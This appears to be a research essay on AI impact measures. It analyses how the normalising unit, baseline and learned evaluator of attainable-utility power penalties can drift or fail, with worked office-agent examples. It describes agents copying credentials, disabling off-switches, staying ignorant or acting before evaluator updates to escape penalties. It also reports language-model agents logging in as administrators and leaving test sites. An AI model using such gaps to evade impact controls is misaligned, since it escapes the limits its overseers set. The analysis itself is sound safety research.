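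A frozen reference gives the same penalties as no unit in every row of the table, because multiplying by 0.03 and dividing by a fixed 0.1 equals multiplying by 0.3. The lowest reading so far also stays at 0.1, because the new reading of 0.2 is higher.

Total no-op ability and a re-measured reference double along with everything else, so the penalties stay the same. That seems right if power is relative to what the agent already has, but it allows larger absolute changes as the agent improves. With total no-op ability as the unit and a λ of 3, an action with a reward of 1 is worth taking whenever it changes attainable utility by less than a third of the no-op total. That limit is 3.3 at the start and 26.7 after three doublings, which is more than five times what the credentials originally added.

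The frozen network that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife prevented this kind of drift, but it did not account for the agent's new abilities.

### When waiting becomes worth more

Suppose instead that the agent learns to make better use of the search and spreadsheet tools it already has. It can achieve much more after a step of waiting, so its no-op ability rises to 40. The archive and the credentials still add 0.5 and 5. With total no-op ability as the unit, the penalty for copying the credentials falls to 0.375, and the agent copies them for a net score of 0.625. Any no-op ability above 15 would have been enough for it to do so.

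Turner gave this as his reason for dropping the unit in 2020, but the table only partly supports him. Total no-op ability weakens the penalty only when it grows proportionally more than the change the action makes. If both double, the penalty stays the same.

In the two-step off-switch example that Turner and colleagues gave in 2019, the change from disabling the switch is 1 whatever the discount factor γ, but the denominator, the value of doing nothing, is γ/(1 − γ). That value is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 249 when γ is 0.996. So if the agent learns to plan further ahead and γ rises this much, the penalty falls from 0.11 of a unit to 0.004, even if nothing else about the agent changes.

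Turner's 2020 illustration points to another cause. If the penalty is divided by no-op ability, taken to be the starting point of each climb, the useful climb from 0.5 to 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8 units. The climb from 0.9 to 0.99, which takes power from people, gets 0.09/0.9, or 0.1 units, so the worse action gets an eighth of the penalty. The denominator accounts for less than a factor of two, since it only rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Most of the drop comes from the numerator, because an agent near the top of the scale has little left to gain. A constant unit would have the same problem.

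The same thing can easily happen in the office. If the agent finds another way into most of the manager's accounts, copying the credentials might add only 1 instead of 5. The penalty is then 0.3 under every formula in the table, so the agent copies the credentials. All the units fail here because the change being divided has shrunk.

Turner and colleagues came closest to testing a growing unit when they varied λ across a set of runs. Multiplying the unit by four has the same effect on the penalty as cutting λ to a quarter. In the crate puzzle, the agent began to cause side effects at small values of λ, as the scaled penalty shrank. This confirms that weakening the penalty in this way changes behaviour on a small board, but the runs don't measure how fast a unit grows as an agent improves.

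Real growth would probably mix these cases. Suppose the agent's no-op ability rises to 40, tidying and copying change its attainable utility by twice as much as before, and the empty file still changes it by 0.1. With total no-op ability as the unit, the penalty for copying is 0.75, which is too weak to stop the agent from taking the credentials. With a re-measured reference as the unit, the agent won't tidy the archive, because the penalty of 0.3 for tidying is too strong.

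### When the reference action turns out to matter

The designers chose saving an empty file as the reference action because it seemed to do nothing. Suppose the agent learns that a script on the company's server runs whatever appears in the shared folder. Saving a file there now lets the agent act on the server, so the reference action's effect on attainable utility rises to 0.5. Copying the credentials originally had 50 times the effect of the reference action but now has only 10 times, so its penalty drops from 1.5 to 0.3.

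*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which Turner proposed the reference action, relies on his expectation that the unit "varies right along with those impacts it scales". That is fair for an agent that doubles in every respect, but it fails as soon as the agent learns something about the reference action in particular.

His safeguards help only in part. Taking the smallest of 50 similar actions is no protection if all 50 save a file in the shared folder. The extra penalty for raising the unit deters an agent from tampering with the folder on purpose, but it does not stop a discovery that comes as a surprise. The penalty may also block too many actions. One critic of the 2018 proposal expected it to rule out about half of all actions by default, a serious problem for an agent with only a few small actions to choose from, and Turner called this a great point.

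Keeping the lowest reading solves the shared folder problem, because the reading stays at 0.1 and the penalty at 1.5. But when every value doubled, the same rule stopped the agent from tidying the archive. A higher reading can mean that the reference action has become important or that everything has, and a rule based only on the reading treats both cases the same way.

The rule also keeps any reading that is falsely low, as the last row of the table shows, and one will eventually occur. Suppose one reading in a thousand is ten times too low, and the errors are independent. With 50 readings at each step, the chance of at least one such error within 100 steps is over 99%. A more capable agent may make fewer errors, but the rule still counts its earlier low readings.

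### Turner's constant budget

In 2018, Turner also predicted that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing material would have the same impact budget as before. The unit is constantly recalculated, so the penalties should stay roughly the same. He added that the agent might make several times as many paperclips, because it would have more efficient ways of using the budget.

There is a good argument for re-measuring the unit when power comes down to resources. Suppose making a paperclip uses 1 unit of energy and setting up a new machine uses 50. For a poor agent, each unit of energy might be worth 0.002 of attainable utility, so the paperclip changes attainable utility by 0.002 and the machine by 0.1. For an agent with a solar system, a unit of energy might be worth only 0.000002, so the changes are 0.000002 and 0.0001. In both cases the machine counts as 50 paperclips. As long as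 the amounts are small compared with what the agent owns, re-measuring the unit makes the budget a fixed quantity of energy, however rich the agent gets.

In the office example, a λ of 0.03 corresponds to a budget of about 33 reference actions. Tidying the archive uses 5 of them, and copying the credentials would use 50. But the credentials give access, and the value of access has no fixed relation to the value of a little energy. A richer agent could extract more from the manager's account, or it could have so many other ways in that the account adds almost nothing. Turner's prediction holds for the machine, but we can infer little from it about the credentials.

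It also fits poorly with his rule of keeping the lowest reading. His argument depends on recalculating the unit, but the rule accepts a new value only when it is lower. The rule causes no trouble when the agent gains the solar system, because the unit falls from 0.002 to 0.000002. If growth makes the reference action matter more, as when every value doubles, the rule keeps the old unit and the budget halves in real terms. And if the agent loses its solar system, the unit stays at 0.000002. One paperclip, at 0.002, then uses 1,000 units, far over a budget of 33, so the agent can't do anything.

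### An agent with perfect control

In the same post, Turner applied the "Omni Test" to his measure. The test supposes that an agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. A good measure should still give a high rating to any influence that people would call large.

An agent like this can undo anything it does, so no action changes what it can achieve. The paperclip signal therefore has zero effect, which makes the unit zero. In that case, Turner's rule makes the agent do nothing, and the measure passes. Turner called this trivial and unrepresentative of how the agent would generally behave.

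The other formulas don't pass. When the unit is total no-op ability or a frozen reference, or when there is no unit, the numerator is zero and the denominator isn't, so an agent with perfect control could do anything without penalty. Passing depends entirely on the special rule for a unit of zero.

That rule applies only when the unit is exactly zero. For an agent with nearly perfect control, the reference action might change attainable utility by a millionth and copying the credentials might change it by five millionths. The unit is then tiny but not zero, so the penalty for copying the credentials is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, and the agent copies them. In practice an agent would estimate these values with some error, so its estimate of the unit would almost never be exactly zero and the rule would almost never apply.

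The same rule also stops an agent at the other extreme, one that is certain to be shut down before the end of the period whatever it does. Turner proved that this agent's long-term unit is zero and that it does nothing. So a unit of zero can mean either that nothing the agent does matters to its future or that it can reverse everything it does. Stopping is reasonable in both cases, but a person looking at the unit couldn't tell which one applies.

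Between these extremes, Turner expected his measure to work better as the agent became more capable. He thought it would be harder to get right for less intelligent agents, which wouldn't see how their abilities to achieve different goals depend on one another, and he expected it to become fully robust sometime before the agent reached human level. That may be right for the numerator, since a smarter agent would notice what the credentials are worth. But the table shows that the denominator can still change enough to undo the benefit. Two years later he worried instead that the penalty would fade as the agent grew more capable, although by then he was discussing total no-op ability rather than the paperclip.

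### The disadvantage of inaction

Turner's 2020 unit, the amount the agent gives up by waiting one step, needs separate treatment because it depends on the best plan the agent knows. It also uses the agent's own task reward, so the figures in the table don't apply to it.

Suppose someone offers the office agent access to a second mailbox, for this step only. Accepting would raise the value of the agent's situation by 0.5 compared with waiting, and the agent has no better option, so the unit is 0.5 and the penalty for accepting is λ. (This ignores immediate rewards and assumes that γ is close to 1.) The agent then discovers that a manager has left a session open, that it will close after this step, and that using it would be worth 5. The agent would now lose 5 by waiting, so the unit is 5. The penalty for accepting the mailbox falls to 0.1λ, although nothing about the mailbox has changed.

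The penalty for using the manager's session is λ, the same as the mailbox penalty before the discovery, but the option is now worth 5 instead of 0.5.

Suppose the agent will later collect the value it gains, and ignore the penalties on later steps. If u is the unit, an option worth g then scores

$$g-\lambda\,\frac{g}{u}=g\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{u}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the same for every option. If λ is above u, every option scores below zero and the agent does nothing. If λ is below u, every option scores above zero and the agent takes the largest. With λ at 0.6, the agent at first turns down the mailbox and does nothing, because 0.5 − 0.6 is −0.1. After the discovery, it uses the manager's session, the most powerful option it knows of, because 5 − 0.6 is 4.4.

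This is close to the sudden switch that Krakovna predicted for a rising λ. The simplified case leaves out tasks with immediate rewards, which can still be worth doing at any λ if they don't improve the agent's position. It may also overstate how sharp the switch is, since later penalties would reduce the value of the larger option. No one seems to have tested either point experimentally.

If the session stayed open indefinitely, the agent could accept the mailbox now and use the session later. With γ at 0.99, waiting one step reduces the value of an option worth 5 by only about 0.05, so the unit would stay at about 0.5 and the penalty for the mailbox at about λ. Using the session immediately would improve the agent's situation by only 0.05 compared with waiting, because the value of the situation already includes the open session. The penalty for using it during the mailbox offer would therefore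 be about 0.1λ. In general, an option that the agent would lose by waiting raises the unit, which lowers the penalty for everything else. When something more urgent has raised the unit, taking an option that will still be there next step carries only a small penalty.

### Units based on people's power

All of these units come from the agent's own abilities. A unit based on people's abilities might be steadier. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes how an AI system could measure human power, but proposes it as something for the system to increase, not as a divisor for a penalty. Heitzig and Potham point out that attainable utility preservation looks at what an agent's actions foreclose from the agent's perspective and doesn't measure what people can do.

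Their measure starts from all the goals a person might have, each of them a set of situations the person would like the world to be in. For each goal g, C is the probability that the person reaches it if they try, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where ζ is a number above 1, and 2 is a natural choice. The result is in bits. Someone who can reach any one of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power, and someone who can reach any one of sixteen has 4. Because ζ is above 1, certainty counts for more than chance, so a person with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has no bits at all.

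This would remove the need for a unit, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1 and rewriting the rewards can't make the measure ten times larger. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also uses formulas chosen so that multiplying every probability by the same factor below 1 leaves the system's decisions unchanged. A uniform change in people's abilities therefore cancels out, much as uniform growth does under total no-op ability.

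This unit would drift, though, because the probabilities depend on what the AI system does, and a person with a helpful assistant can reach more goals than one without. Suppose the office designers divide the change in the agent's attainable utility by the number of goals its manager can reach. The manager can reach 4 goals for certain alone, so with λ at 1.2 the penalties start at 0.15 and 1.5. When the agent becomes good enough to help, the manager can reach 16, and the penalty for copying the manager's credentials falls from 1.5 to 1.2 × 5/16, or 0.375, the same as when the agent's own no-op ability rose to 40. If the designers divide by the manager's power in bits, the penalty falls less, because that power only doubles from 2 bits to 4. But the penalty still drops to 0.75, and the agent still copies the credentials.

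One clear advantage of a unit like this is that the penalty doubles if the agent's abilities double while the manager's stay the same. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system which increases people's power might gain even more power for itself, for example by doing research that produces some findings only it can understand. Dividing the agent's gains by people's power would penalize that imbalance more heavily. It would also stop the agent from tidying the archive, as a frozen reference does.

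Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment shows that a system can directly change the measure. In a small gridworld, a locked door stood between a person and their goal, and the robot didn't know what the goal was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, because this increased the number of places the person could reach. Heitzig and Potham wanted this behaviour, but if the person's power had been the unit of a power penalty, the robot would also have lowered the penalty on everything it did next.

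A similar objection arose in a forum debate about putting possible human values on a common scale. The proposal was to measure each value by the gap between the best and worst the person could do by its standards. One participant found it strange that the scale would depend on how capable the person was. The reply was that this was intended, and that the gap would be huge for a person about to program an AI.

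Dividing by the power of a whole group causes a simpler problem. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores with a formula that gives most weight to the people with the least power:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here h runs over the people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. With ξ at 1, two people who can each choose freely between two goals have 1 bit each, and their combined score is 0. With three such people it is about −0.58. These values are harmless when the score is used as an objective, since the system only compares situations. But if the penalty were divided by the score, it would be infinite for an office of two such people and become a bonus for an office of three.

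A unit can exclude the agent's help by measuring what people could do if the agent were switched off. The 2026 paper's analysis of off-switches distinguishes the power a person has with the robot's help from the lesser power they have without it. The robot controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use one of the buttons or the gap between their power with and without help is too large. A more capable robot would widen that gap, so under this objective, improvement eventually gives the robot a reason to disable the pause button too.

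People's power without the agent wouldn't rise just because the agent became more helpful. It could fall if the staff forgot how to process claims by hand, and the penalty would then rise, which seems a reasonable response to growing dependence. Heitzig and Potham make a related suggestion for their own objective, which is that the system could assume a small chance, at any time, that it will start to act at random or even try to minimize people's power. This would give it a reason to leave people less dependent on it. They also mention requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting value, but warn that this might be impossible to satisfy. A unit fixed at the starting value wouldn't drift, but it would have the same drawback as a frozen reference.

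Even with the agent switched off, someone has to estimate what people could do, and in these papers the estimate comes from the system's own model. The model includes a number β for how reliably a person picks the option that serves their goal. Suppose the manager has 20 buttons, each leading to a different goal, and there is no discount for delay. With β at 3, the model gives the manager a 51% chance of pressing the right button and a power of 2.4 bits, or 5.3 goals. With β at 4, the chance is 74% and the power is 3.5 bits, or 11 goals. A penalty that divides by the number of goals falls by about half, from 1.5 to 0.72 for the credentials, even though the manager hasn't changed. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave.

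## Gains from acting and gains from learning

An agent's estimate of its own power can rise without the agent acting, much as the estimate of the manager's power rose when only the system's model changed. Its attainable utility goes up when it notices something it had missed or when its developers train it further. A power penalty excludes these increases because of which two quantities it subtracts.

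### Two actions, one evaluator

At each step, the penalty compares the value of acting with the value of waiting, both estimated by the agent's current evaluator. If the evaluator improves between steps, the next penalty uses the improved evaluator for both values. Because the penalty never compares new estimates with old ones, the improvement itself adds no penalty, however large it is.

Suppose the office agent links its account to the company's supplier system. That night the company installs an update that makes the agent better at its work in general and much better at using supplier systems. The old and new evaluators give these attainable utilities:

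| Situation | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, before linking | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| After waiting one step | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| After linking the account | 11 | 20 | 9 |

The agent's estimate was 10 before the link and is 20 after the link and the update. The penalty for linking, before any division by a unit, was 1.

### Splitting the rise into three parts

The rise of 10 can come from what the agent learned, from what it did, or from changes that would have happened if it had waited. Call the old evaluator V₀ and the new one V₁. As before, s is the present situation, s′ the situation after the action and s″ the situation after doing nothing. Adding and subtracting V₀(s′) and V₀(s″) leaves the total unchanged, so

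$$V_1(s')-V_0(s)=\big[V_1(s')-V_0(s')\big]+\big[V_0(s')-V_0(s'')\big]+\big[V_0(s'')-V_0(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the learning gain, 20 − 11 = 9. The second is the acting gain, 11 − 10 = 1. The third is what would have happened anyway, 10 − 10 = 0.

The same total also splits another way, with the new evaluator judging the action:

$$V_1(s')-V_0(s)=\big[V_1(s)-V_0(s)\big]+\big[V_1(s')-V_1(s'')\big]+\big[V_1(s'')-V_1(s)\big]$$

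Now the learning gain is 14 − 10 = 4, the acting gain is 20 − 14 = 6, and the last part is still 0. The total is 10 with either evaluator, but the acting gain is 1 with the old evaluator and 6 with the new one.

The 5-point difference arises only when the agent has both the link and the update. The update was worth 4 to an agent that had waited and 9 to one that had linked its account, and arithmetic doesn't settle whether to credit the extra 5 to the link or to the update. Splitting it equally would credit the link with 3.5, a value that neither evaluator gives.

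Each evaluator suits a different purpose. A penalty has to influence the agent's choice, so it can only use the gain in power the agent could estimate when it chose, which was 1. Designers who want to know how much power the link gives the agent today need the current figure, 6. The penalty therefore depends on the order of events. An agent that links first and learns later is penalized 1, while an agent that learns first and links later is penalized 6, although both end up with the same access and skills.

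The split between gains from acting and gains from learning applies to each auxiliary goal separately, before the penalty takes absolute values. If learning raises a goal's value by 3 and the action then lowers it by 3, the total change is zero, but the penalty for the action is still 3.

### Ideal values and learned values

The problem does not arise on paper. The definition of attainable utility assumes the best possible way of acting. Its ideal value therefore depends on the situation, the available actions, how the world responds, the reward and the discount factor, but not on the agent's skill. A robot that has never opened a door and one that has opened thousands have the same optimal value if they have the same body and stand in the same room. With ideal values, V₀ and V₁ are the same function, the learning gain is always zero, and the two ways of splitting the total agree. (A new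 tool is different, because it adds to the available actions and so changes even the ideal value.)

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe AUP as a measure that abstracts away from the policies agents actually follow. This is accurate for AUP's definition, but the implementations use estimates. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues call the learned Q-function a "stand-in" for the optimal one.

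A related method rewards an agent for staying able to complete tasks it might be given later. According to *Be Considerate* (2021), the method assumes optimal values, which depend on what the agent can do. But in the experiments in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a Q-learning agent learned the extra reward while it explored, using a sample of 10 possible tasks. Its estimate of the extra reward therefore changed during those runs, even though the reward computed from optimal values stayed fixed.

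A learned value can rise because the estimate is catching up with an ability the agent already had, because the agent has become able to do more, or because the new estimate is mistaken. The value alone isn't enough to tell which.

Some evidence suggests that the quality of the evaluator affects behaviour. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tried auxiliary rewards built from 1, 4, 16 or 64 learned features of the board. In most settings, side effects increased with the number of features. Their data showed that the richer rewards were harder to learn, and they suggest that the agent ended up with a poorer Q-function as a result. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they didn't separate this effect from other effects of changing the reward.

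### What the convergence proofs cover

The 2019 convergence proofs by Turner and colleagues need four assumptions:

- The numbers of situations and actions are finite.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation forever, while gradually coming to prefer the one that looks best.
- The step sizes of its updates add up to infinity but their squares don't, as with 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.
- The unit settles on a positive number.

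Ordinary Q-learning converges under the first three conditions, so each auxiliary Q-value eventually gets arbitrarily close to its ideal value. The penalty uses two of these values for each of the n goals, or 2n in total. If every Q-value is within ε/(2n) of its ideal value, the penalty is within ε of its ideal value.

The measured change is next divided by the unit, and a small unit magnifies the error. Suppose the office agent's penalty for copying the credentials is 1.5, and the measured change of 5 and the unit can each be wrong by 0.05. With total no-op ability as the unit, 10, the penalty lies between 1.48 and 1.52. With the reference action as the unit, 0.1, it lies between 0.99 and 3.03, and at 0.99 the agent copies the credentials. Both versions eventually converge, but the version with the smaller unit needs far more accurate estimates before it behaves as the designers intended.

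Finally, the agent's values for the penalized reward converge because the reward itself converges. Errors in the reward add up over the agent's planning horizon, so with γ at 0.996, the proof guarantees that the final values are within 1 of their limit only once the reward is within 0.002 of its limit.

All of this describes the end of learning, when the evaluator has stopped changing and the learning gain is zero. The proofs don't show how quickly learning reaches that point or limit how far off the penalty can be before then. A Q-learner usually starts with the same estimate for every action, so every action, including the worst one, starts with a penalty of zero. The 2019 experiments stopped after 6,000 practice runs. They used a step size of 1 throughout, which breaks the third assumption but does no harm on boards where the outcome of every move is certain.

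Turner and colleagues note that even in SafeLife, where the agent trained its evaluator first, the agent can still make serious mistakes during training, because the method shapes only its final behaviour. A commercial agent that gets a new model every few months never reaches the limit that the proofs describe.

### A door, a manual, a key and a new model

Suppose a storeroom door has been unlocked since morning and the office agent notices at noon. Its estimates of its current power and of its power if it waits both rise from 10 to 14. The penalty is zero, which is reasonable because the agent did nothing.

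The penalty is also zero if the agent unlocked the door itself, say by restarting a fuse box without knowing that it controlled the lock. At the time of the restart, the old evaluator assigned the same value to acting and waiting. By noon, the door is open whether the agent acts or waits, so the stepwise baseline does not penalize the agent for it at any later step. The inaction baseline would count the open door once the evaluator had improved, because the door would still be locked if the agent had never acted.

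Designers may also want the penalty to leave out changes that come from learning. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner describes an agent that thinks its operator probably won't switch it off, and then sees the operator getting the switch ready. The agent's prospects get much worse, though it has done nothing. From that step on, Turner compares each action with a baseline in which shutdown is coming, so disabling the switch carries a large penalty. If the baseline were still the agent's earlier, optimistic estimate, staying switched on would look like no change.

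Reading a manual is harder to classify because it is an action that produces knowledge. In the 2019 gridworlds, the situation is the arrangement of the board, which doesn't include the agent's knowledge, so anything the agent learns can only change the evaluator. In the 2018 design, the situation is the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Having read the manual is part of that history, so the benefit is an acting gain.

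If the evaluator takes the agent's knowledge into account, the penalty can be lower if the agent stays ignorant. Suppose a technician will offer, in the next step only, to run a script on the agent's server. The script is equally likely to raise the agent's single auxiliary value from 10 to 16 or lower it to 4, and the agent has time to read the instructions first.

- If the agent doesn't read them and accepts, its expected value is still 10, the same as if it refuses. The penalty is zero.
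- If it reads them, it can accept only when the script helps, so its expected value becomes 13, the average of 16 and 10. Reading carries a penalty of 3, and accepting a helpful script carries another 6.

The blind gamble incurs no penalty because the formula averages over outcomes before it takes the absolute value. The agent's estimates are correct given what it knows, so better learning wouldn't remove the problem.

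An access key from an operator belongs mostly to the third part of the split. If the operator hands it over whatever the agent does, and it raises the value of the situation from 10 to 16, the estimate for waiting is also 16 and the penalty is zero. But if the agent had to ask for the key, the request is an action, and without it there would be no key. Whether the agent is penalized then depends on whether its evaluator predicted, when the agent asked, that the operator would agree. An evaluator that missed this would treat the key as something the agent would have received anyway.

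In the simplest case, the company installs a more capable model overnight, and the value of the unchanged situation rises from 10 to 14. All 4 points are learning gain, and the penalty is zero because no step's comparison includes them.

### When the agent improves itself

In 2018, Turner argued that AUP would steeply penalize an agent for improving itself. An improvement only helps if it makes the agent more capable for at least one step of the current period. Being more capable raises the agent's ability to achieve nearly every goal, and the penalty adds up those increases. He expected an agent under the penalty to make only the small, task-specific improvements it needed. His main penalty is measured after the agent's plan finishes, so it would miss a temporary improvement that had worn off by then. He proposed also measuring immediately after each action and using the larger result.

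In the same post, he lists as a flaw that his setup doesn't allow a formal treatment of self-improvement. The formula already treats the agent as a perfect planner, so better reasoning adds nothing. An extra server or a new kind of access would still count because it changes what the agent can do, but a better planning algorithm, the kind of self-improvement people worry about most, would not. To include it, the evaluator would have to estimate what the agent will actually manage with its present abilities and predict what it would manage with better ones.

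Timing limits the argument even for improvements that do count. Suppose that over the next 100 steps the office agent can earn 0.005 per step for an auxiliary goal, and that setting up extra servers would double this to 0.01. Once the servers are running, its attainable utility is 1. If it waits one step just before completing the set-up, it can still finish one step later, so its attainable utility is 0.99. Each step of the set-up therefore changes attainable utility by 0.01. If one paperclip changes it by 0.002, a budget of 33 paperclips allows a total change of 0.066, which is enough for a set-up of six steps but not seven.

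The size of the improvement doesn't affect the penalty here. If the agent started at 0.001 per step, so that the servers multiplied its output by ten, the penalty for each step would still be 0.01. The penalty depends on how much time the agent saves by improving now instead of later. Turner's steep penalty applies to slow improvements and one-time opportunities. If the servers are available for this step only, the choice is between 1 and 0.5, a change of 250 paperclips.

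He also mentioned that an improvement would escape the penalty if it worked only while the agent pursued its own task, because it would leave the agent's other abilities unchanged. He thought a separate check would catch it by flagging actions that an ordinary agent pursuing the task wouldn't take.

The argument does not cover improvement through outside training, because the agent does not choose it. The SafeLife agents are a small example. As they trained under the penalty for 3.9 million steps, an algorithm adjusted their networks and their scores rose. The penalty never applied to these adjustments because they were not actions in the game. An agent that writes its own training data or asks its developers for an upgrade is an intermediate case. The request is an action, and the penalty would apply to it if the evaluator could predict how the developers would respond and how much more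 capable the agent would become.

### Measured power in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how much power language-model agents have, and the results vary with the model. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure empowerment in bits. Empowerment is how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens later, so it is zero if all the agent's actions lead to the same outcome. Unlike attainable utility, it involves no goals or rewards.

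The program learns from records of an agent's behaviour. It trains one predictor to recognize later observations from the current one, and a second that also gets the agent's action. The estimate is the second predictor's average advantage over the first. In small text games, where the answer can be calculated directly, the estimates ranked situations in much the same order as the direct calculation did (a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94).

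Different agents had quite different empowerment estimates in the same environment. On a board with movable boxes, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 when the prompt no longer told the model to reason step by step. In simulated airline customer service, the estimates for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, from smallest to largest. These differences are learning gains in this section's sense because the environment stayed the same and the agent became more able.

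The clearest case is a shopping website where agents had to find a username and password and log in as the administrator. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory failed all 182 of its attempts, and GPT-4o without memory failed all 20. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when agents typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when they typed invalid ones. Real empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can. If a company replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, the same password page would become far more useful to its agent. A power penalty might apply when the new agent logs in, but not when the company installs it.

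A measure like this could be used to record learning gains, but it can be wrong in ways that matter for that purpose. On four simulated websites, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks and GPT-4o completed 92, yet o3 had lower empowerment on all four, perhaps partly because it took more steps to finish. Judged by empowerment, replacing GPT-4o with o3 would look like a loss of power. In simulated retail customer service, where every model failed over 90% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they made up invalid commands and got varied error messages back.

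Qwen2.5 scored surprisingly high on a copy of Reddit because in about 40% of its attempts it left the test site, mostly for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the score as artificially inflated, since leaving didn't help with the task. But an agent that can reach the open internet does have more options, so for a power penalty the high score may be more accurate than they suggest.

An empowerment estimate depends as much on the evaluator as on the agent. Training the estimator three times on the same records of GPT-4o-mini on the Reddit copy gave 0.47, 0.43 and 0.37 bits, a spread larger than the gap between the two biggest Qwen models in the airline test. Song and colleagues also gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and statistics from the text games, and asked it for scores. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. A company that changed its model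 and its measurement method at the same time couldn't tell which had caused a jump in the estimate.

Yang and colleagues capture the effect of training by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. In their gridworlds, an assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues other goals. They compare the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant to its empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, so the difference includes the effect of everything the assistant learned in training. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the setup, and more capable assistants didn't always do more damage.

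Their measure covers the bystander's power, not the assistant's. To apply the same comparison to an agent's own power, designers would have to choose a reference agent. Nearly all of the agent's current ability would count as a gain over an agent that acts at random, but only what the latest update added would count as a gain over last month's model.

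## Resetting the comparison after new options are found

A company that updates its agent every month also has to decide whether to keep the old measurements for the agent's power penalty or replace them with new ones. Replacing them is a reset, and designers can reset three things separately.

- Resetting the baseline changes the situation with which the penalty compares an action. Under the inaction baseline, for example, designers could say that the imagined history in which the agent never acts begins today and not on the day of deployment.
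- Resetting the unit changes the number by which the penalty divides.
- Resetting the evaluator changes where all the estimates come from, and so it usually changes the unit too.

The 2019 version of AUP makes all of these changes automatically. The stepwise baseline moves forward at every step, the unit (total no-op ability) changes with the agent's current situation, and the evaluator changes whenever the agent learns. In the SafeLife experiments, only the baseline moved once the agent began training under the penalty, because the team had frozen the evaluator and used no unit.

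### Does a reset hide growth or reveal it?

The argument that a reset hides growth depends on both values in a penalty coming from the same evaluator, as the last section explained. Suppose replacing the evaluator raises the value of the agent's present situation from 10 to 14. The last penalty before the replacement uses only old values and the first penalty after it uses only new ones, so neither includes the gain of 4 from learning.

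Designers could try to recover the missing 4 points by storing the old figure of 10 and comparing every later situation with it. The agent would then receive a penalty of 4, before division, for doing nothing or for any action that left its abilities unchanged. It could avoid this penalty only by giving up 4 points of ability, perhaps by destroying something useful. A comparison across two evaluators therefore works badly as a penalty, even if it is useful as a record.

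The opposite argument is that a reset lets the penalty catch gains in power that it would otherwise keep missing. If an evaluator doesn't model an option, the agent isn't penalized for securing it, as with the spare keys at the front door. A new evaluator that does model the option gives different values to securing it and to waiting, so from then on the agent is penalized for securing it.

The program that Krakovna and colleagues used in their gridworlds illustrates both arguments. It starts by treating every state of the board as unreachable from every other, and corrects this only when the agent makes a move. A room the agent has never entered therefore counts as unreachable from both the baseline and the agent's current state, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Once the agent walks through the door, the program updates the room's reachability from every state already recorded as leading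 to the door. Locking the door will now incur a penalty, in line with the second argument. But gaining access to the room incurred none, in line with the first argument, because the room entered both sides of the comparison at once.

In their version of attainable utility, the program also replaces an estimate only when the new one is higher. This is reasonable on boards where each move always has the same result. But if someone changed the locks in a building, the estimate would stay too high, and the agent would still be penalized for access to a room it could no longer enter.

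Both arguments are sound, and they concern different quantities. With a new evaluator, the comparison leaves out the rise in value of what the agent already has but includes the penalty for what it does next.

The case for replacing the evaluator is strongest when the agent keeps learning and the evaluator stays fixed. In SafeLife, the agents trained for millions of steps against a frozen evaluator. Such an agent could learn to use something the evaluator doesn't model, then deliberately take it without penalty. If the agent also expected a better evaluator soon, it would have a reason to act before the replacement.

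Another way to avoid the problem is to measure power without an evaluator. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's power in a state as the set of actions available to it there, which for a language-model agent means the tools it can call. If the list of tools is complete, a new tool appears on it as soon as the agent gets it, whether or not anyone knows what the tool can be used for. The list doesn't change when the agent learns to use the same tools better, so this definition captures many acting gains but misses nearly all learning gains.

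### A key to the server room

Suppose the company also has a small robot that delivers the post, with a total attainable utility of 10. The robot passes the server room key lying on the floor, which a cleaner will pick up at the next step if the robot doesn't. An evaluator whose model includes what the key opens calculates a total of 16 with the key and 10 without it, while an evaluator whose model omits this calculates 10 either way. The table shows the robot's penalty in units of total no-op ability, before multiplying by λ.

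| When the evaluator learns what the key opens | Cost of taking the key | Cost of giving it back later |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot takes it | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| After the robot takes it | 0 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the robot picks up the key without penalty under the old evaluator. When the evaluator improves, the value of standing still with the key goes from 10 to 16, so the key is now part of the baseline and returning it counts as a loss. With λ at 3, which suited the office agent under this unit, the penalty for returning the key is 1.125. If the reward for returning it on request is 1, the robot keeps it.

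The result is better if a guard is already reaching for the key. The robot will then lose the key whether it hands it over or waits, so handing it over carries no penalty. Snatching it away would change the robot's attainable utility by 6 compared with waiting, and would be penalized by 0.6 of a unit. So the robot won't offer the key unprompted, but it has good reason not to fight over it.

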